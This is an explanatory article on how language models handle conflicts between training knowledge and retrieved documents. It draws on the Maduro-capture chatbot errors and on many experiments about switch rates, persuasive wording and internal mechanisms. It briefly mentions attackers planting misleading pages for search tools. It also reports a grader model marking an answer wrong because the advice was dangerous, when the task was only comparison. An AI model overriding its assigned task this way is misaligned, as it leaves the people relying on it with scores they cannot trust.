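# Coherence of a language model's beliefs when training knowledge and retrieved context conflict

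## What does it mean for a model's training knowledge and its context to conflict?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, draws its answers from two sources. One is the information it learned in training, which stays fixed once the model is finished. The other is its context, the text it is given when it is used: the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company running the service, and often web pages that a search tool has just fetched. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and the training supports another. Computer scientists took up the problem around 2021, in work on question-answering systems, and have mostly treated it as a matter of accuracy. It also bears on belief, because a model that gives one answer with a document and the opposite answer without it may have no settled view on the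 question.

A well-known case followed the US capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and a capture. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

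Wired attributed the errors to the models' training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, and called them expected behavior. The Tow Center instead blamed the automated routing that decides whether to search for each query, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when its researchers asked the same question on 5 January, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly said that its system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected a couple of hours after the first failure and suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched it. These explanations rest on a handful of queries, and no outsider saw the router at work, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI patched the answer or the router searched on one occasion and not on another.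 In either case, the trained model probably stayed the same while the text it was given changed.

Stale data does not fully explain the replies, though. Information from late 2025 is good evidence that Maduro was president then, but almost no evidence about whether soldiers seized him on 3 January 2026. Either system could have answered that it had no information about such an event, but both denied that it had happened.

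ChatGPT apparently had no news report in its context on 3 January, only a question that presupposed the capture, so the case needs a small change to be useful for studying conflict. Suppose the search had worked. A model whose training text runs to the end of 2024 has learned that Maduro governs Venezuela. A user consults it in January 2026, and its context contains a news report of the capture. Should the model answer from the report or from its training, and what, if anything, does it then believe?

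### Weights, context and cutoff

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions fit an enormous collection of text. For example, thousands of pages pair Maduro's name with the presidency of Venezuela, and training on each page changes the weights slightly. The finished model then completes "The president of Venezuela is" with his name, even though nobody entered that fact directly. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without being given a document.

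The context is all the text the model receives when it is used, including any statement of today's date. The current Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* accept a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Retrieval means fetching documents, for example by web search, and adding them to the context before the model answers. This does not change the weights. An instance is a single run of a model on a particular context. Many instances can share the same weights but have quite different contexts, so ChatGPT's answer on 5 January could contradict the one it gave Wired on 3 January without any change to the underlying model.

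Memory and context are hard to separate because a model needs its weights even to process a document. It learned English, and who Maduro is, during training. Researchers who ask whether an answer came from memory or from context are in effect asking which of the two would have had to change for the answer to change.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic publishes the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and keeps a separate date for the end of the training data. The published date is June 2026 for its current line, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, gives a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for the successor and a release date of 17 November, so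 the model's knowledge was six months old at release.

Other models have a longer gap between cutoff and release. Pawel Jozefiak compared 20 models in September 2026 in *How Stale Is Your AI?* and found that Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro that February with a cutoff of January 2025, thirteen months earlier. Developers had published cutoffs for only 10 of the 20 models. People go on using a model for months or years after its release, so the deployment date, which is the date on which someone is using the model, gets further from the cutoff every day. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still on Jozefiak's list of current models in September 2026, although its training data stopped in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

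### Where the disagreement lies

The usual classification comes from the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). It sorts conflicts by where the two conflicting claims are located and illustrates them with the question of which team has won the most football World Cups.

In a context-memory conflict, the context disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that Brazil held the record for World Cup titles as of April 2023, with five, while a retrieved document lists Germany as the record holder. The Maduro example is also a context-memory conflict.

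In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when one retrieved document supports the answer Germany and another supports Brazil. One search can produce both an inter-context and a context-memory conflict. For example, a search for the president of Venezuela on 5 January 2026 might well have returned a report of Maduro's capture together with an older page that still listed him as president.

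In an intra-memory conflict, a model's parametric knowledge yields different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Xu and colleagues trace this mainly to inconsistent claims in the training data. They add two further causes. Attempts to edit a single fact in the weights may change the answer to one phrasing but not another, and models pick each next token partly at random, so even an identical question can get two answers. Their survey cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4, then the leading model, was inconsistent in 13% of cases on commonsense questions. It also cites an experiment from the same year with a probe, a tool that extracts information from a model's internal states, whose accuracy differed by 40% from that of the model's written answers. The weights can therefore contain the correct fact even when the model's answer does not, so "what the model knows" depends on how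 someone asks.

Other papers classify conflicts a little differently. *ConflictBank* (2024) has two main classes, retrieved and embedded conflicts, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) adds disagreement between one model and another. The threefold scheme is still used, though. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applied it in October of that year to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Agent builders use "memory" in a different sense, to mean records that the system saves and later feeds back in as text, such as facts about the user. These records are part of the context, so a clash between them and the agent's stored instructions for a task is an inter-context conflict.

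Research has covered the three types unevenly. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) observes that context-memory conflict has had most of the attention since retrieval became common, while *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names only two notable studies of conflict within memory. This gap is a problem for anyone studying models' beliefs. If a model already gives two different answers about Venezuela from memory, depending on how the question is worded, then the experimenter's choice of wording partly determines which "memory" a news report contradicts.

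### Why memory and context disagree

A context-memory conflict does not by itself show which side to trust. That depends on its cause, and there are at least four.

The document may be false. For example, the page that gave Germany the World Cup record was wrong when the survey appeared, and a model should have ignored it. Attackers also plant misleading pages where search tools will find them.

What the model learned in training may have been false from the start. Training text contains many popular errors, and a model trained on many pages with the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may repeat it. If a document corrects the claim, the model should follow the document. Xu and colleagues discuss such errors under intra-memory conflict, but a model can also hold a mistaken belief consistently until a document contradicts it.

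The model's training knowledge may be out of date, as with Maduro. *Conflicts in Texts* describes updated information as a prevalent cause of conflict. In this case, the old and new information can both be true of their own dates. Maduro governed Venezuela in 2024, and US forces captured him in January 2026. The two contradict each other only if the model treats what it learned about 2024 as a description of the present. Some models also dispute the present date itself, as Google's Gemini 3 did. Xu and colleagues review three remedies for outdated knowledge and find a drawback in each. Editing individual facts can leave the model inconsistent, continued training on new text takes a lot of computing and can erase older knowledge, and retrieval makes conflicts inevitable because it supplies new information without changing what the model learned in training.

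Finally, a model's training knowledge and a document may use the same name for different things. A document about US states may say that the capital of Georgia is Atlanta, while the model has learned that the capital of Georgia, the country, is Tbilisi. Both claims are true, and only the interpretation of the name needs to change. The research literature has a category of "semantic" conflict that sounds like this one, but the label can mean something else. *MillStone* (2025), describing the conflicts in the *ConflictBank* dataset, explains it in terms of claims whose logical structure does not make sense.

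Xu and colleagues count only two causes of context-memory conflict, outdated memory and misinformation in the context. The context is right in the first case and wrong in the second, which supports their main practical point that always following one source will fail on a whole class of conflicts. They judge existing remedies ineffective for this reason.

A model also can't tell from a claim's topic whether the claim is true. On the day of Maduro's capture, true reports circulated together with forged pictures. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that some photographs of Maduro under guard at an airfield came from Google's AI tools, and PolitiFact reported on another image whose maker admitted generating it. A model that dismissed everything about the raid would have rejected the true reports along with the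 forged pictures.

Experiments on conflict mostly use false documents, because these are easy to make. The experimenter takes a true passage and swaps one name for another, or has a language model write a passage supporting a wrong answer. Results from such tests may carry over poorly to the Maduro case, where the surprising document is accurate. Xu and colleagues point out that a conflict exists only relative to a particular model. A report of the capture contradicts what a model with a 2024 cutoff has learned, but a model trained through June 2026 would already know about it.

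### Belief and coherence

Asking whether a model's beliefs are coherent assumes that it has beliefs. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides answers and actions across many situations. One correct reply about Venezuela is therefore not enough to show that a model believes the capture happened. The model should also answer correctly when the question is reworded, draw consequences from the capture, and act on it when nobody has mentioned it.

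It is disputed whether any language model has states like this. Marcus holds that pure language models correlate words and "lack stable, revisable world models", which would rule out belief in anything like the ordinary sense. *MillStone* uses the word "belief" but keeps it in quotation marks. The working sense makes the dispute partly testable, because one can check how widely a piece of information guides a model's behavior. What else belief might require is a question for philosophers of mind.

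Coherence also comes in several kinds, and a model can have one without another. The simplest is agreement among answers. A model lacks it if it says in one answer that Maduro is in US custody and in the next that he is in the presidential palace. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models answered a question and then, when asked to confirm, denied their own answer. Answers that agree with each other can still be false. ChatGPT's denial on 3 January, for example, was consistent with everything it had learned up to September 2024, and included an explanation of why the user might be confused.

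A stricter kind of coherence requires degrees of belief, or credences, to follow the rules of probability. Credences run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If A is the claim that US forces captured Maduro, then P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and for any further claim B, P(A and B) can be no higher than P(A). Suppose a model's credence is 0.8 that the capture happened and 0.4 that it did not. It might still answer "yes, they captured him" every time it is asked, so its answers would agree even though its credences add up to 1.2. The rules also govern learning, so evidence that is more likely if A is false than if A is true should lower the credence in A. Language models compute probabilities for the next token, and inferring credences about claims like A from those probabilities requires a further argument.

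A model's actions can also be inconsistent with the beliefs it states. Imagine that the model, with the news report in its context, correctly tells a user that Maduro is in custody. The user then asks it to draft a letter to the president of Venezuela, and the draft opens "Dear President Maduro". Taken alone, the answer about the capture looks like a belief. The letter suggests that the report affected only the model's answers about the news, and that the model still relied on older information from training when drafting the letter.

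## Which source does a model follow when the two disagree?

Most experiments on knowledge conflict use short factual questions, because thousands of longer texts, such as letters to presidents, would take a long time to score. The experimenter first asks a question with no document in the context, such as what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, and records the answer (here, malaria) as the model's memory. The experimenter then adds a passage that supports a different answer, such as a biography in which Tesla catches cholera, and asks again. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer to the one in the passage.

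The Tesla question comes from Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, and their results show why the definition of the switch rate needs some care. With the passage in front of it, Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, gave the document's answer 77.0% of the time on average, repeated its memory 1.6% of the time, and gave some third answer 21.3% of the time. As a share of all answers, the switch rate is 77%. But Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, use a "context-following rate" that leaves out third answers:

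C / (C + M)

Here C is the number of answers that agree with the context, and M is the number that agree with memory. The same Llama results give a score of 98% on this measure. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Whether the model can see its first answer when it answers again also matters. If that answer stays in the conversation, the model may repeat it because it has already said it rather than because of what it learned in training. For this reason, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of when models change their minds, treats the visibility of the first answer as a separate factor from the model's initial confidence and the advice it receives.

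### Swapped names, invented passages and real documents

The early results differed widely. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested models on passages with swapped names. In one, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. According to Kortukov and colleagues, models kept their original answer on up to 20% of the questions in one dataset and up to 75% in another, which used news articles. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues objected that passages like these are incoherent. They used a language model to write their own false passages, including one that makes the Mauritanian town of Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and gives it a royal palace. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which tries to reconcile the two studies, reports that models followed such passages 96% of the time.

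Both experiments set a false document against a correct memory, so whenever a model switched to the document, its answer got worse. Kortukov and colleagues tested the reverse case. They kept only the questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave it the unaltered document containing the right answer. Across six datasets, the three models in their main analysis kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They concluded that models rarely ignore retrieved documents enough for it to be a significant problem in practice.

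That conclusion is probably too strong. The paper's sample prompt includes an instruction to extract the answer directly from the context, which leaves the model little room to answer from memory. Selecting wrong answers also tends to select weak memories, because a model usually guesses when it lacks the information.

There is separate evidence that the prompt's instructions and the fame of the fact both affect which source a model follows. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 questions, each with a false document, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. When the prompt restricted the models to the document, they gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time and never the true one. Earlier work by the same researcher, on five model families, found that models tend to keep famous facts and give up obscure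 ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Maduro's presidency was very famous, so models might reject a report of his capture more often than the figures of Kortukov and colleagues suggest.

Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory if it also appeared somewhere in the passage, even when the passage gave the correct one. For example, a model asked about a Super Bowl halftime show was given a passage stating that Coldplay had headlined it, with Beyoncé as a guest. It still answered Beyoncé, which was its answer from memory. To test whether the wrong answer's presence was a cause, the researchers added that answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one dataset, the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. This is also a concern for the Venezuelan case, because almost any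 report of the capture will contain Maduro's name, and many will call him president.

### Why studies report both clinging and obeying

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) show in *Task Matters* that the same model can favor its training knowledge or the context depending on the task, whereas some papers conclude that models favor training knowledge and others that they favor context. They collected claims that a model affirmed under several wordings while rejecting the alternative. They paired each claim with a passage that agreed with it, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it absurdly. For instance, if a model affirms that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to an alien dance party. The number of usable questions ranged from 177 for the small model OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for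 GPT-5.2.

The researchers used these passages in five tasks. Models had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, report both views, or answer from two passages that disagreed. Conflict made little difference to copying, but it greatly reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy when the model had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Accuracy on that task was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model, 33.7% when it contradicted the model plausibly, and 71.8% when it contradicted the model absurdly. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones it agreed with. An experimenter who ran only one of these two tasks would therefore conclude that GPT-5.2 favors whichever source that task told it to ignore.

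The fall to 33.7% is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgment. The plausible contradictions came from datasets of questions on which real sources support more than one answer, so some of the switches may have been reasonable. When Sun and colleagues varied how forcefully the prompt stated the instruction in tests on two small models, the pattern across passages stayed much the same.

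*Three Regimes* adds the number of passages as a factor. It cites a 2022 study in which models gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages to read. But when the context supports both sides, models tend to follow the passage that agrees with their memory.

| What varies | Memory tends to win | Context tends to win | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Incoherent or absurd | Fluent and plausible | *Three Regimes*; Sun and colleagues |
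| Amount of text | One passage for each side | Many passages | *Three Regimes* |
| Fact | Famous | Obscure | Jeripity Venkata |
| Instruction | Use your own knowledge | Use only the document | Jeripity Venkata; Sun and colleagues |
| Model | Larger (in two of three families) | Smaller | Du and colleagues |

The task can override any of these tendencies. For example, GPT-5.2 still lost 17 points on the memory task when the passages were absurd.

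Conflict can also distort the scoring. Many studies use a language model to grade free-text answers, and the grader's own knowledge from training can affect its marks. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 50 answers against a reference and found that it agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the answer repeated the passage's recommendation of motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the task was only to compare the answer with the reference. The researchers used multiple-choice questions for most of their tests to avoid this problem.

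### Users, documents and false retrieval

In a real conversation, the user makes claims too. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics, each in 13 versions. One version contained only the question, and the others added a right or wrong claim from a user, a document, or both, in either order.

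They measured each source's influence by how much it multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on everyday questions, knowing the answer unaided multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by about 11, and a correct user by about 8. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Llama models gave users slightly more weight than documents before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and favored documents only afterward.

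A model that prefers documents may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. To test this, Li and colleagues measured how often a model kept a correct answer when a source contradicted it, and how often it accepted a correction when its own answer was wrong. A model that always followed the source would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, and a model that never did would score the reverse. Both total 1, so a higher total suggests some ability to tell true claims from false ones. With documents, the models averaged about 0.31 and 0.90, for a total of 1.21. They accepted most corrections but also gave up a correct answer about two times in three when a document contradicted it, behaviour that Li and colleagues call "impressionable".

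Even the remaining discrimination may not come from judging the source. A model that keeps the answers it is confident about would also score above 1, as long as it tends to be more confident when it is right.

Training can help. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples with all 13 combinations of claims. The share of correct answers it kept rose from 0.18 to 0.67, while the share of corrections it accepted fell from 0.92 to 0.65. The sum of the two rates rose from 1.10 to 1.32, so the model did get better at telling when to change its answer. But part of the increase in correct answers kept came from the model keeping its answers more often, whether or not they were correct.

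In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 500 questions that invite popular errors, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the most common misconception as the only retrieved text. The model answered 15.0% of the questions correctly. The test was designed as a worst case, and the researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy on the same questions without the text, so we can't tell how many it would otherwise have answered correctly.

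Their larger test used 2,250 passages altered in ways such as swapping names or adding a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with these passages, and three Claude models scored between 76% and 79%. Gemini scored 44.7% without a passage, so the altered passages helped it on balance, presumably because they kept much of the useful information. Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have made them harder for it than for Claude.

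Chen and colleagues then added an instruction to override the passage where it conflicts with established facts, which raised Gemini's score to 73.5%. A longer procedure, in which the model writes out both answers and finds the premise on which they differ, raised it to 78.1%. But with unaltered passages, the longer procedure lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. A system whose searches usually return good documents would lose more accuracy than it gained from the longer procedure.

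### Do models follow a source because it is reliable?

It often makes sense for a model to follow a document over its training, especially if that training ended a year ago, but it should do so because the source is likely to be right. Du and colleagues tested how much the wording of a claim matters, apart from its content. They wrote 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each, for a total of 65,778 statements, and checked whether 16 models with 1 to 30 billion weights then accepted the claim and rejected the truth.

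Some of the differences were sensible. Models were less likely to accept a claim when the speaker hedged it or said it was something their brother believed. Appeals to a reference work were more persuasive than average, which is generally reasonable. But a tone suited to small children ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") was also more persuasive than average, although tone has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

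The opening "Suppose London is the capital of France" also got above-average agreement. This result is hard to interpret, because a person who answered "yes, London" would just be going along with the hypothetical. A context-following rate does not distinguish that from a change of belief.

Repetition is a clearer case of a bad reason to follow a source. When Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages and asked for both views, a common error was to report only the view that contradicted the model's memory. This mistake made up 23.1% of errors on average, and 48.1% when the contradicting passage was repeated several times, although the extra copies contained no new evidence. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right, at about the same length, left the figure at 23.2%.

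Fluency seems to matter as well. Li and colleagues found that models relied less on their own knowledge when a claim was written to suit the particular question than when it simply stated an answer. Claims written this way also nearly erased the difference in how much the models followed users and documents, apparently because natural wording made the source matter less.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain why it switched sources. Jeripity Venkata looked at 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts. The reasoning was almost as similar in these cases (0.784 on a scale where identical texts score 1) as in cases where the answers agreed (0.817). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both when it partly accepted a document that called Seki a politician and when it rejected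 the document. Those facts fit either conclusion, so they don't explain the choice between them. The comparison of scores is a little unfair, because it removed phrases such as "the document says" beforehand, and a model would use such phrases to explain which source it followed.

A more direct approach is to vary the source's reliability and see whether the model's answers change. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), following earlier work on news outlets, describes two ways a model can fail. It may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly but not use that judgment. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of the source by attributing equally plausible facts to governments, newspapers and social media. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies the presentation instead, and includes statistics that the described study could not have produced, such as a margin of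 error far too small for 2,400 participants. A model that weighs evidence properly should trust a source less after seeing such figures.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told models how reliable a source was, so the models didn't have to estimate it. Each prompt gave the source's record, accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, and its estimate of how often a coin lands heads. A good reasoner would discount the less accurate source's estimate from the start, and drop it once actual tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they examined most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both. Since the prompt stated the source's reliability, the other models seem to have failed to use that information.

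### How firmly does a model hold its answer?

The switch rate records what a model answers now. It doesn't record how much evidence it would take to change the answer again. *Same Answer, Different Future* calls these the content and the weight of a belief, and measures them with coin tosses because there the right answer is known exactly. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and then sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

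p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5 for the probability of heads. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51, because the second is based on more tosses and so has more weight.

To measure weight, the researchers give a model some evidence, add new tosses, and see how far its estimate moves. They define

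w = m × a / S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the new. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. In other words, a belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64 tosses.

In nine open models, a prompt listing the outcomes of 64 coin tosses produced a belief as strong as 20 to 53 tosses would justify, depending on the model and the wording of the question. When the prompt gave only the totals, which contain the same information about the coin, the range was 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. Three models' beliefs barely changed when 16 new outcomes continued the old list on the same line, but did change when the new outcomes were on a separate line.

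Reasoning largely closed the gap between the weight models gave a full list of tosses and the weight they gave its totals. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they treated the same evidence as worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't store how much evidence supports an answer and has to recover it from the text each time.

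If that holds for news as well as coins, two models could both accept the report of Maduro's capture, but when a user pastes in a denial, one might return to its old answer at once while the other might need strong evidence to do so. Both would have the same switch rate. The coin experiments covered neither retrieved documents nor knowledge from training, so nobody can yet estimate how many reports would carry as much weight with a model as a well-known fact like Maduro's presidency.

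*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested how models revise their beliefs over longer conversations. It used invented puzzles so that models could not answer from training knowledge. In one puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers. Suppose it is told that 3, 8, 1 fits the rule. That rules out "the numbers ascend" but not "the sum is greater than 10". If a later message says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit after all, the model should reconsider "the numbers ascend" and reject "the sum is greater than 10".

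The researchers counted three kinds of failure on this puzzle: changing the set of possible rules when nothing relevant had happened, not changing it properly after a correction, and letting irrelevant text affect it. Qwen3.5-9B had failure rates of 47%, 60% and 84%, respectively. One bad run out of several counted as a failure, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Corrections worked less well the longer the original error had stood. Among the irrelevant additions, appeals to authority did the most damage, ahead of flattery and emotional pressure.

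These failures occurred even though the model had no training knowledge to rely on. A model can also keep relying on an earlier part of its context, so some of what looks like reliance on training knowledge in other experiments may be a more general difficulty with revising. A prompt that spelled out the correct procedure gave mixed results and sometimes made Qwen3.5-9B worse. Training that rewarded the right set of rules worked much better, cutting failures after corrections from 60% to 8% on new examples of the same puzzle and from 63% to 21% on a different puzzle about faulty circuits. It also cut failures caused by irrelevant text on the number puzzle from 84% to 19%, although the training examples had contained no irrelevant text.

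## What happens inside the model when memory and context disagree?

Suppose a model reads the report of Maduro's capture and correctly answers that he is in custody. The old answer is still in the weights, but it is less clear what happened to it during this run. The model may never have recalled it, or may have recalled it but relied more on the report's answer. Or the old answer may still be active somewhere in the network, where it could affect other output, such as a letter that opens "Dear President Maduro".

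### How researchers trace an answer

Current language models turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a few dozen layers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, so a head could carry "custody" from the news report to the place where the answer will appear. Its feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Many researchers regard the feed-forward layers as the main store of facts, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, write the output of one as a sum:

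FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a fixed list of numbers learned in training, and each a measures how strongly the current input activates that v. On this view, Maduro's name activates units that add information about Venezuela and its presidency. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers test which parts of the model matter by altering them. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero and see how the answer changes. In activation patching, they record a component's activity in one run and insert it into another, for example from a run without the news report into a run with it. If the model then answers that Maduro is in office, that component's activity affects the choice. With a third method, the logit lens, researchers observe the model without altering it. They convert the residual stream at an intermediate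 layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. This gives an idea of which answer is most likely at that point, though it is less reliable in early layers.

### Memory heads and context heads

In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They reported that some attention heads promoted the remembered answer and others promoted the answer in the prompt. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues called these memory heads and context heads, and showed that removing heads of one kind shifted the model toward the other source. If competition between heads fully explained the conflict, the remembered answer would lose only because the prompt's answer had stronger support.

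An attention head's role can change with the context. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, asked the small model Gemma for the capitals of countries in three conditions: with no false information, after one false sentence, and after a fluent false paragraph. Switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph, so the head supported the memorized answer in the first case and the document's answer in the second. Two of the four heads with the largest effect after a single sentence reversed in this way.

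Larger components were no more consistent. Switching off almost any of them made the remembered answer less likely when there was no conflict, as expected if they all help with recall, but more likely when the context was a fluent false paragraph. Only 6 of the 26 attention modules and 1 of the feed-forward layers raised the remembered answer's probability in all three conditions. The researchers propose that a component's effect depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

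This also makes it hard to control the model's answer by intervening on individual heads. After a fluent false paragraph, Gemma gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it to only 0.14. To avoid this problem, Li, Chen and Tong developed JuICE, which runs the model twice on the same prompt. It saves the outputs of a few heads that had consistent effects in all conditions, then adds scaled copies of those outputs during the second run. JuICE almost completely reversed the preference for the document, even with fluent false paragraphs, so the remembered answer could be recovered while the document was still in the context.

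In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capital-city experiments on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. In every model family, the logit lens showed a clear separation between the remembered answer and the prompt's answer only in the second half of the network. Wording alone could change how often a model answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. For example, asking Qwen3-14B a plain question can give very different results from having it complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Because wording can matter this much, it seems wrong to describe the model as relying on memory to a fixed degree.

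Sometimes a model has no remembered answer that conflicts with the context. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recall without any conflict and found that the GPT-2 models, and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, could not name the author of a single book in the test. These models seemed to follow the context very faithfully on such questions, but they had no remembered answer to override.

### Does the model recall the old answer at all?

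The strongest evidence that a document can prevent recall comes from models that process both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven such models a false written statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked about the subject either by name or with a picture. They used only cases where the model could identify the subject and knew the true fact. Most of the models gave the remembered answer more often with pictures. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no such gap.

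To explain the gap, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's own tokens to the false statement. When the question used a name, the models shifted strongly toward the remembered answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers kept the block in place but inserted the feed-forward outputs from a normal run. So in a normal run, the document's answer seems to win largely because the document stops the feed-forward layers from adding the remembered fact, rather than because attention writes that answer over a weak memory. With a picture, the model needs more layers to work out what it shows, and the feed-forward layers have mostly done their work before the conflict can affect them.

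In these cases, much of the remembered answer is suppressed early, at the tokens for the subject, so it never reaches the stage where it could compete with the answer from the context. This is compatible with the late separation that Fouilhé and colleagues saw, because they looked at the last token of the prompt, where the model picks its answer.

A passage might suppress memory without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study which reported that, when a passage came first, six models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, a text about medieval poetry could stop a model from naming the director of *The Dark Knight*. The explanation offered is hard to accept, though, because it refers to attention heads that lose the context and feed-forward layers that inject too much remembered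 knowledge, both of which would make a model more likely to answer from memory.

The effect of irrelevant text also varies by model. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. It fell by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models. Irrelevant text can change how much a model relies on memory and context, but it doesn't always suppress memory.

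### When the weights hold both answers

An intra-memory conflict exists before the model reads any document. *Where Knowledge Collides* created such conflicts deliberately, using biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography with one detail changed, such as the university. The researchers trained four small models on these texts and a second version of each model on a set without the contradictions.

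The entropy of each version's next-token probabilities measures how uncertain it was at each layer. Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell in both versions until about layer 40. It then kept falling toward 0 in the consistent version but rose toward 1 in the version trained on contradictions. That version had apparently begun to settle on one university before the second gained much probability.

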